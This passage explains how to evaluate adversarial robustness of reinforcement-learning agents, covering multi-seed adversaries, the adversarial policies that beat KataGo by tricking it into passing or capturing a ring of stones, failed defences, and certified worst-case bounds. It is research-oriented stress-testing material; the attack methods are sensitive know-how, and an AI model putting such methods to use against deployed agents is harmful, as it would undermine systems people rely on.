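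As with PGD, the evaluator should also check whether doubling the number of steps makes the attack stronger. A flat learning curve is only weak evidence that the adversary has found the worst case, because it may be stuck with a poor strategy. Training adversaries from several random seeds can reveal this. Suppose five adversaries trained with the same settings reduce the agent's return to 900, 950, 2,400, 2,600 and 3,100. Three runs missed a strategy that the other two found, and another run might lower the return further. Similar returns across seeds are more reassuring, although every run could share the same weakness.

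The evaluator should also train different kinds of adversary, particularly kinds the agent has not trained against. On Hopper, an agent trained in alternation with PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD but 1,529 under the ordinary learned adversary, so testing it only with PA-AD would have overestimated its worst-case score by almost 1,000. The evaluator also needs to train new adversaries against the finished agent, because the adversary from alternating training learned against earlier versions of the agent, and the agent learned to resist it.

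### Opponents that only play the game

In a two-player game, an attacker may not need to alter the agent's observations. Gleave and colleagues introduced a threat model in which the attacker controls the opposing player and can make only ordinary moves, and they trained such opponents against simulated robots. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) note in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that one such opponent unexpectedly learned to distract the agent visually instead of pushing it.

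*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used the same threat model against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Go programs choose moves by searching through continuations, and they normally predict the opponent's replies with their own network. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

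The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It found a different weakness, so an evaluator who stopped after the repair would have wrongly considered the problem solved. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

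| KataGo's search, in positions per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but KataGo still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, so it was not winning by being a better Go player than KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help. The adversary itself transferred poorly to other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

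KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The existing adversary's wins gradually fell to 0 out of 50 against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The score of 0 out of 50 had measured robustness only to the old adversary. The extra training took 1,155 GPU-days, about half as much as the original training, and improved the adversary less per GPU-day, so the defence did increase the compute needed for the attack.

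*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on capturing a ring of stones, so the defended programs had learned to counter particular versions of this attack but not the attack in general.

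### Guarantees for agents

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method called RADIAL and two ways to estimate the worst-case return of an agent with discrete actions. Both estimates start by propagating bounds through the network to list the actions that a perturbation within the budget might cause. The list includes every action that such a perturbation can cause, but it may also include some that none can.

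The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest return over every possible sequence of listed actions. If the agent and the environment are deterministic, this is a true lower bound on the return from a given starting state. There are so many sequences that the calculation is practical only for very short episodes.

The greedy worst-case reward is computed along a single sequence of actions. Each step takes the listed action with the lowest value according to the agent's network, or the lowest probability if the network outputs probabilities. Computation time grows only linearly with episode length, but the result is not a bound. In the two-step example, the values are 5 for braking and 10 for turning, so the greedy method chooses braking and gives a result of 5, while the exhaustive method finds −5. The greedy result can also be too low, because the list may include impossible actions.

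Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two methods on the first 80 frames of Freeway, counting how often the agent was certain to score a point. The methods agreed on every episode at three of five budgets. At the other two, the greedy method gave too optimistic a result in three of 40 episodes. This agreement is encouraging, but delayed harm has little time to develop in 80 frames.

The greedy method is still useful as a warning. On RoadRunner at a budget of 1/255, an agent trained with an earlier robust method scored 44,300 under PGD, but its greedy worst-case reward was 0. The RADIAL agent scored 44,445 under PGD and had a greedy worst-case reward of 45,770. The zero is a strong reason to train an adversary against the earlier agent, though it doesn't prove that the agent is fragile, since loose bounds could have caused it.

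Everett and colleagues use bounds to choose actions as well as to check them. Their method assumes that the agent's observation may be wrong by up to a stated amount. For each action, the agent computes a guaranteed lower limit on the network's value over all the states it might be in, then takes the action with the highest lower limit. If the value of driving straight on could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and the value of swerving from 6 to 7, an ordinary agent might drive on, but this agent swerves because 6 is higher than 2.

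The method also limits how much better another action could have been:

$$Q(s_0,a^{*})-Q(s_0,a)\le\max_{a'}Q_u(a')-Q_l(a),$$

where $s_0$ is the unknown true state, $a^{*}$ the best action there, $a$ the chosen action, and $Q_u$ and $Q_l$ the upper and lower limits on the values. In the example, swerving is at most $10-6=4$ worse than the best action.

This guarantee covers a single decision and relies on the network's own values, which Everett and colleagues assume are correct. If the network has learned the wrong value for swerving, the certificate will be wrong too. Even with perfect values, small losses can add up over an episode. If the agent can lose up to 4 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound on the total loss is $4/(1-0.99)=400$, which is too loose to be useful when the values are around 10.

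The method recovered much of the performance lost to disturbed observations in simulated collision avoidance and pole balancing. However, the attack took a single gradient step and assumed that the agent chose actions in the ordinary way, not by its cautious rule. An adversary trained against the complete agent, including that rule, would be a much harder test.
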